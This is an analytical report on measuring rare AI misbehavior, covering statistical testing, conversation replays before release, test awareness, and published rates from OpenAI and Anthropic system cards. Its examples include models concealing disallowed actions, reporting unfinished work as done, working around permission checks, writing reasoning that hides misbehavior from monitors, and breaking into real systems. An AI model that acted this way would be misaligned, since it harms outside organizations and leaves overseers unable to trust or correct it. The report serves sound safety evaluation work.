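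The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% among the tests. With 20 behaviors, each test must reach the 0.25% level, and detecting a doubling from one in a million takes about 45 million conversations per version instead of 24 million. Controlling the false discovery rate is less demanding because it limits the expected share of false alarms among reported changes, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This suits a first screening, when the developer can retest each reported change on new data.

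Checking one behavior repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a team tests its accumulated data after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Using a cutoff of about 1% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%, but the team may need to collect up to about 30% more data.

Another method lets the team compare the versions after every event. A score starts at 1. Each event from the new version multiplies it by 4/3, and each event from the old version multiplies it by 2/3. Each factor is the probability that the event would come from that version if the new version's rate were double the old one's, divided by the probability if the rates were equal. If the versions have equal rates and equal exposure, the score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, no matter how often the team checks it.

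If the rate has doubled, the score reaches 40 after about 67 events on average, or 22 million conversations per version, though an unlucky run could take much longer. Either a worse model or riskier traffic could raise the score, so users must be randomly assigned to versions, just as they must for a single test at the end.

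## Replaying past conversations through a new model

Deployment simulation lets a developer check before release whether a new model misbehaves more often than the old one. The developer takes past conversations, removes the old model's reply to one of the user's messages, and has the new model reply instead. An A/B test can make a similar comparison, but only by exposing real users to any misbehavior.

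Williams and colleagues tested this method on the reasoning models from four OpenAI releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. OpenAI has since replayed conversations before releasing newer models, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists replay among the company's methods. Many of the misbehaviors in the GPT-5.6 system card came from replays, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

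### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for types of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
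4. Fix the grader's instructions for each type of misbehavior, then grade the replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked for a summary of a report and then asked which of its figures came from a web search. If the random draw picks the second message, the new model receives the first request, the old model's summary and the question about sources. It writes only the answer to that question, so a failure that builds up over several of the new model's own replies can't appear. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but found no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

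The study covered 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

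### Predicting which rates will rise

OpenAI already had another way to predict whether a new model would be better or worse. Its "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content. With three changes of model, that gives 27 changes in rate to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Replays predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7. Across all 27 changes, replays were right for 20 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

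The gap among the large changes comes from two categories. The difficult prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the four models, so they predicted no change three times, and each counted as an error. The other two errors that replays avoided were both about helping with violent crime. Some of the "large" changes may also be due to chance. The rate of extremist replies fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a drop from about four cases to two in samples of 200,000.

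Even so, the extremism result shows a practical advantage of replays. A fixed set of prompts can't show further improvement once every model passes it, and someone has to build a new set for each behavior. The same replay can be used to measure every category that has a grader. Across all 20 categories, replays predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

### Predicting the rates themselves

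OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

But a developer could have forecast GPT-5.4's rates about as well by assuming that it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Based on the published rates for the 20 categories, that assumption also has a median error of about 1.5-fold. Its correlation with the real rates is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replay forecasts. Both correlations are high because the real rates range from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that roughly separates common from rare misbehavior will correlate well with them.

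Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of whether replays would beat this assumption. They scored each forecast p against the observed rate q with

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This loss is smallest when p equals q and grows quickly when p is far too low. Replays had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher (p-value = 0.66), so the test provided no evidence of an overall advantage.

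Common misbehaviors dominate the average, and the two largest contributions nearly cancel. The replay correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. GPT-5.2's rate was 65 per 100,000, the forecast was 198, and the real rate was 207. The replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, but the real rate rose to 322.

The comparison with difficult prompts came out better, but the way it was carried out makes it weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, then improved the replay process after release and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found two mistakes. One had made the difficult prompts seem less accurate than they were. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of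 no change seem worse than it was.

| Version of the analysis | Replay against unchanged rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing results | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

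Williams and colleagues say the p = 0.047 in the last row should not be called confirmatory, because that row includes changes made after the results were known. Only the first row contains forecasts made before the release, and those did not significantly beat either alternative.

The difficult prompts were also a fragile baseline. To turn their scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category, using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about nonviolent crime, so the line for that category forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

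Replays had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, this split favors replays, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change and has only the forecasts to go by. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's real rates. In five of these categories the rate moved in the predicted direction, but harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking rose after a forecast that they would fall.

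The harassment error shows why it is safer to compare a replay with another replay than with a real rate. The replay estimated GPT-5.4's rate at 36.5 per 100,000, far below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0, but GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4, a rise of 13%. A replay of GPT-5.2 had given 37.6, so the method was underestimating harassment for both models. Comparing the two replays shows almost no change. The 12-of-13 result uses this kind of comparison, in which a constant bias cancels out.

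### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 100 million replies, a developer would have expected 1,700 cases and got 35,200. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast, too low by a factor of about three.

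A replay can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is its rate when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast.
- B is its rate when replaying its own later conversations.
- C is its real rate.

The overall error is the product of the two separate ones:

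A/C = A/B × B/C

A/B compares different conversations in the same replay system, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. B/C compares the replay system with the real service on the same kind of conversations. The two errors can cancel out. If changed conversations double a forecast and a flaw in the replay halves it, the forecast is right by accident.

The replay system caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced the real service perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the replay system accounted for at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay system generated replies with different software from the real service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

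This is encouraging, because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will do. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from two similar models released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

The full breakdown requires conversations with the new model, so it is only possible after release. Before release, a developer can still replay the current model on its own conversations and compare the resulting rate with its real rate. A large gap in some category is a reason to distrust the new model's forecast for that category.

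Real rates also change after release. In a typical category, the weekly rates for one model varied more than the average rate changed from one release to the next, though the largest changes occurred between releases. Whatever its cause, the weekly variation limits how accurate any single forecast can be. Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against rates from the second and third weeks after release, and a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong two months later.

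The study's findings suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. The study itself sampled from a long period, which covers more kinds of use but resembles the new model's traffic less closely.

### Whether models recognize a replay

Because replays use real requests, they contain few of the clues that reveal an ordinary test. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behavior in real use, in replays of its own conversations and in traditional tests. They measured how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified the transcript as a test. They also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and how often the model considered how someone might grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming.

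| | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. On every measure, replays were much closer to real use than the alignment tests were, but they were not identical. The second row represents about 54 cases in real use and 21 in a replay of the same size, a gap too large to be chance.

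The 26.8% in that row is also less typical of alignment tests than it looks. It is an average over 15 sets of tests for scheming, and most of it comes from one of those sets, which had about 6,000 sabotage tests and a rate of 43.7%. Eight of the other 14 sets had no cases.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's agent safety tests than in comparable real situations. Developers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Developers therefore can't correct a traditional test's results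 by assuming that recognition always hides misbehavior, so it is more useful to keep the model from recognizing the test.

### Replaying agents without letting them act

Chat replies are fairly easy to replay, but agents are harder because their actions can change real systems. A replayed agent with real tools might cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting a database, and without any tools it can't do the task.

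Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command or sends a web request, this simulator writes the result. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command gets the identical result, including any temporary failure
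- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 measured realism by comparing one real and one simulated ending to the same task and picking the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misbehavior rates were also just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

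Neither result provides much evidence about rare failures. A simulator that never reproduced the rare tool faults that lead agents to misbehave could still score close to 50%. The first of the aids helps by copying failures from the original record, but it becomes less useful when the new model takes different steps in the task.

### What outside researchers can do

Academics and government testers can't usually see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether they could instead replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them.

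In the main paper, forecasts from about 100,000 WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. With a 2.44-fold error, a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 could mean a real rate of about 8 or 49 per 100,000. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat prompts through GPT-5.1 also revealed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although people wrote those prompts before GPT-5.1 existed.

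In their companion article, Sheahan and Carroll compared five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. They also repeated the grading without the models' reasoning, since outsiders usually can't read it. The average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for misaligned behavior, but it grew about threefold for concealed uncertainty.

WildChat is a much weaker guide to the failures that matter most in agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behavior, since these six categories make up most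 of that group. The two figures may have been averaged differently. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, so nobody has tested WildChat as a guide to coding agents.

Researchers can also use a public collection of conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those 11, the replay ranking was almost identical to the Petri ranking (a correlation of 0.97).

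The agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts drive both rankings. The sample size favors this second explanation, because a behavior needs a rate of about 1 in 3,300 to have a 95% chance of appearing even once in 10,000 prompts. The WildChat ranking must therefore depend on fairly common faults.

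### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated the severity of each final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

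OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. The system card lists 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). Neither model received a flag at level 4, which means misbehavior as part of a broader plan.

Astra's rate was 0.47 times Sol's, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70 if we treat the counts as independent, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap. We can conclude much less from the absence of level-4 flags. By the rule of three, it rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, even if the monitor would catch every case. At a rate just below that, 100 million such tasks would produce about 5,500 cases.

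Treating the counts as independent wastes information, because both models did the same tasks. A paired analysis sorts the tasks by whether both models received a serious flag (a), only Sol did (b), only Astra did (c) or neither did. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

√[(b + c)/((a + b)(a + c))]

The card gives the totals, a + b = 73 and a + c = 34, but not a itself. The more the flagged tasks overlap, the more precise the comparison becomes:

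| Flags for both (a) | Only Sol (b) | Only Astra (c) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 34 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| 20 | 53 | 14 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| 34 | 39 | 0 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

A paired analysis would also need a record of which tasks came from the same employee or project, because every interval in the table is too narrow if the flags cluster by employee or project.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of replayed tasks compared with 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. In the test of realism, the judge chose Astra's replayed version over the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this test the more informative measure, and it also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in real use and in the replay.

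Astra's awareness of being tested seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of tasks, or about 5,200. To explain the gap, awareness would have had to prevent 39 additional serious actions in those tasks, a rate about 11 times higher than in Astra's other tasks. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags. However, Astra may also have noticed tests without mentioning them.

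A more serious concern is that the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious actions, the two models' true rates would be equal only if it caught 42% of Astra's. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are recognizable without the reasoning, so a drop that large seems unlikely for those. For subtler deception, the replay can't show whether Astra misbehaves less or its reasoning just reveals less.

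Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although flags at levels 1 and 2 together fell from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra. OpenAI treats all of these results mainly as evidence about internal use, since its engineers' tasks differ from its customers'.

### Failures too rare for a replay

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI states that the method's limit is 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no case. A replay of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the rate is about 1 in 67,000 or higher.

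They propose stratified sampling, which oversamples conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then corrects for this with weights, as in importance sampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a classifier could pick out the riskiest 1% of conversations, which contain 80% of the failures. Replaying a million of these would give about eight failures, while replaying a million random conversations would have about a 10% chance of giving even one. Each of the eight would then get a weight of 1/100 in the estimate of the overall rate.

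The developer would need 100 million conversations to find a million in the riskiest 1%. It would also have to replay some of the other 99% to catch failures there. The classifier has to recognize risky conversations before the new model replies, and the new model may fail in different situations from the old one.

Old conversations, however they are chosen, cannot include requests that people start making only after a more capable model exists. The long-running model that OpenAI paused using internally had failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Conversations with earlier models would contain few tasks that long, so replaying them would probably have missed some of those failures too.

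## Reading published rates of concealment and drastic action

Two figures from 2026 for coding agents that hide or evade something differ by a factor of at least 20,000. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of the model in fewer than 1 in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of real coding sessions. Five questions help to explain such a gap, and they apply to any published rate:

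1. What did the developer count?
2. Out of how many opportunities?
3. In which traffic?
4. What detector found the cases?
5. What chance did the detector have of missing one?

Both figures count whole coding sessions, so the unit of counting doesn't explain the difference. Much of the difference comes from which behaviors were included. Anthropic counted clear attempts to cover something up, while the 2% also includes sessions in which agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. The traffic and detectors also differed, so we can't tell from these two figures which agents are more deceptive.

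### Concealment by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The most prominent figure in its system card is that concealment occurred in under 0.001% of interactions. This figure covers cases in internal testing where earlier versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognize as disallowed and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then reasoned that its submitted answer shouldn't be too accurate. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the project's change history.

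At 100 million interactions, a rate of 0.001% would mean 1,000 concealments. The card gives similar ceilings for other behaviors, in several different units:

| Behavior | Published ceiling | Most events in 100 million of that unit |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing a disallowed action | 0.001% of interactions | 1,000 |
| Clear cover-up found by the monitor | 1 in a million Claude Code transcripts | 100 |
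| Trying to get around a restriction | 0.01% of completions | 10,000 |
| Clearly dishonest behavior | 0.0002% of completions | 200 |
| Unauthorized transfer of data | 0.0002% of completions | 200 |

A completion is a single model output, and one coding transcript can contain hundreds of them. The third row would therefore allow far more than 10,000 events in 100 million transcripts.

The card doesn't give the number of interactions or concealments behind the 0.001%, so we can't tell whether that figure allows for chance. The card describes three cases. If those were the only ones, a rate below 0.001% means the testing included more than 300,000 interactions. But three cases in just over 300,000 interactions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 34,000, or 2,900 concealments in 100 million. If Anthropic found only half of the cases that occurred, the limit would be nearly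 6,000 in 100 million.

The word "clear" also matters, because a monitor that reads only text might not count ambiguous cases. Anthropic looked at the model's internal activations during the known episodes and found patterns associated with concealment, even where the model's text left its awareness ambiguous.

None of these projections transfers directly to the model that Anthropic released. The earlier versions predate some of Anthropic's most effective training against such behavior. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version, which suggests an improvement, but we would need the number of final-version transcripts to calculate an upper limit on its rate. The work also differed, since Anthropic's staff produced the internal traffic while the partners used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher where the possibility of a cover-up is more salient.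 The 1,000 is best read as a ceiling for the earlier versions if they had continued the same internal work for 100 million interactions.

The card also shows how much the setting can matter. During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It escalated its access when something blocked it, a broader category of behavior, in about 0.2% of episodes. That is at least 20 times the ceiling for getting around restrictions in internal use, but the training rate is per episode and the internal rate is per completion, and Anthropic used different software to find the cases.

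### What the 24-hour review missed

Anthropic held back the first version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week's real prompts to internal coding agents. They found some warning signs, such as fabricated steps in the model's work and a better ability to complete secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. But they saw no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

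The review missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only in later internal use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's intent.

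Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated auditor does not imitate very long sessions well, and the worst behavior occurred in those sessions. The small testing group couldn't reproduce the variety of real work, and the short testing period encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Sample size was also a problem, because many of the worst behaviors are rare. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a review of 30,000 realistic sessions has only a 26% chance of including it.

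Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with more tests that run inside real agent software. That should make the review more realistic, but a day of testing will still contain far fewer cases than months of use.

### Five examples from 886 uses of Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes five failures by Mythos 5. They come from a sample of 886 day-to-day internal uses of a nearly final version. Anthropic included them to show where Mythos 5 falls short of the company's human researchers and engineers, not to measure misbehavior.

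Claude searched the transcripts with two prompts. One asked for issues that were unambiguously problems and seemed fixable, and the other for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the issues into clusters and chose examples for their severity, representativeness, breadth and understandability. Five chosen examples can't give a rate, so "5 in 886" would be meaningless. But the card also reports the size of each example's cluster, which does allow a rough calculation:

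| Cluster | Flagged uses | Share of 886 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% | 3.3% to 6.3% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% | 1.0% to 2.9% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Invented key details | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.0% |

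These are the rates at which Claude flagged issues. To turn them into rates of the behavior, we would need to know how many flags were wrong and how many issues the prompts missed. For example, a well-hidden deception might not look unambiguously like a problem. The intervals also assume that the 886 were a random sample of internal use, and the card doesn't describe how Anthropic drew them.

The third cluster is the closest to the concealment reported for Mythos Preview. In the example, Claude found that a code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. It tried to list a human as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

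The 1% rate in that cluster is about 100 times the 0.01% ceiling for getting around restrictions in the Mythos Preview card. Much of that gap could arise because the first figure is a share of uses and the second is a share of completions. One use can contain many completions, and one quoted session has at least 482 turns. If a typical use contained 200 completions, and each affected use had one workaround, 1% of uses would be about 0.005% of completions, which is below the earlier ceiling. The two figures therefore don't show that the newer model is worse.

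### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, the prompt gave Claude a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and it then got into a real security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that scan new packages.
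- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model got into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In its first disclosure, on July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, explains that this search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

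Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Dividing 7 by 481 million gives about 1 in 69 million. The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, and dividing 6 by 141,006 gives about 1 in 23,500. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often Claude breaks into real systems when it has the opportunity. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably contained no such opportunity, and all four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which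 Claude had a hacking task, a false assurance that it was offline and a working connection, but Anthropic doesn't report that number.

Once a model is in that situation, the rate can be very high. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, partly because the models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But the results show how an event can be extremely rare in a company's logs yet likely in one kind of task.

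Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence about the wider search's recall. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such incidents, the exact 95% interval for recall would be 40% to 100%. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Claude also never saw any transcript that the first scan missed.

In a separate test, Anthropic ran its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the incidents. They missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviors reliably.

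Anthropic also changed how it classified the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, it considered the behavior misaligned. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. A count of "misaligned break-ins" would have gone from zero in July to several in September without any new incident. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the four incidents, so none would count as concealment.

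A fifth case has a clear denominator. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an exact interval from 10% to 36%. This rate is usable for that exercise under those conditions, but it gives almost no information about ordinary customers, who rarely ask for a cyberattack and whose models have safeguards.

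### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's report on its unreleased long-running model gives no rate. The model's failures in internal use, which earlier tests had missed, occurred mainly because it kept trying where previous models had given up. In one task, its instructions were to share results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour, the model found a way past its restrictions and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had abandoned that part of the task.

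One example is enough to show that such failures can happen, and the report does that. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, users, hours of use or failures, so we can't tell whether the model broke out in one task in ten or one in 10,000. For a model that can work for days, a rate per task might not be very useful, since longer tasks have more opportunities to go wrong. Failures per 1,000 hours of work would make it easier to compare the model with ones that stop sooner.

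The results after OpenAI added safeguards have the same problem. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. If that period covered only 100 tasks, the rate could still be as high as 3%. The new safeguards may also have made the model's users more careful.

Severity is another judgment that affects the count. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, it gave a low severity rating to every misaligned action that the safeguards missed. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before running. An analyst who classified actions by what they could have done, instead of what they did, might have rated the command higher.

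### Whether the evidence shows that risk is low

Developers also have to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have no rate to publish. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far, but also more capable and used with more autonomy. By August it rated the risk "low", which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes was an increase from "very low".

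Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument with three main parts. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills to misbehave unnoticed. It expects little harm from known misalignment and thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't discovered. It also thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, though it is less confident about undiscovered, pervasive misalignment.

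The claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" combines four weaker ones. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its attempts to train misaligned models on purpose and its review of the training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together these are stronger evidence than any one alone only to the extent that they don't fail for the same reason. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test could pass the alignment tests, and an earlier model that did the same could have made past experience look reassuring. Anthropic lists more widespread awareness of tests among its report's limitations, along with stronger covert capabilities and sudden changes as models grow.

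In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

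Both sides therefore rely on the models' limits, but they disagree about how much the rest of the evidence adds. How much a clean result adds depends on how likely the tests and monitoring were to reveal a problem. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.6% if the tests and monitoring would reveal the tendency 95% of the time, but only to 8% if they would reveal it 20% of the time. METR is unsure which case applies, and more clean results from the same methods wouldn't settle that.

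METR's own reason for agreeing that the risk is low is that models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason also weakens with each more capable model, so the argument has to rely more on evidence about alignment and monitoring.

A clean record in public use can help show that a model poses little risk. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. That happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that a serious event can go unnoticed in a company's logs for months. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model could in principle avoid acting at all, or act only in ways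 that people wouldn't notice for many months, in which case a clean record wouldn't be enough to show that it was aligned. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions during that process. For its separate investigation of the four break-ins, METR has much wider access, including to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
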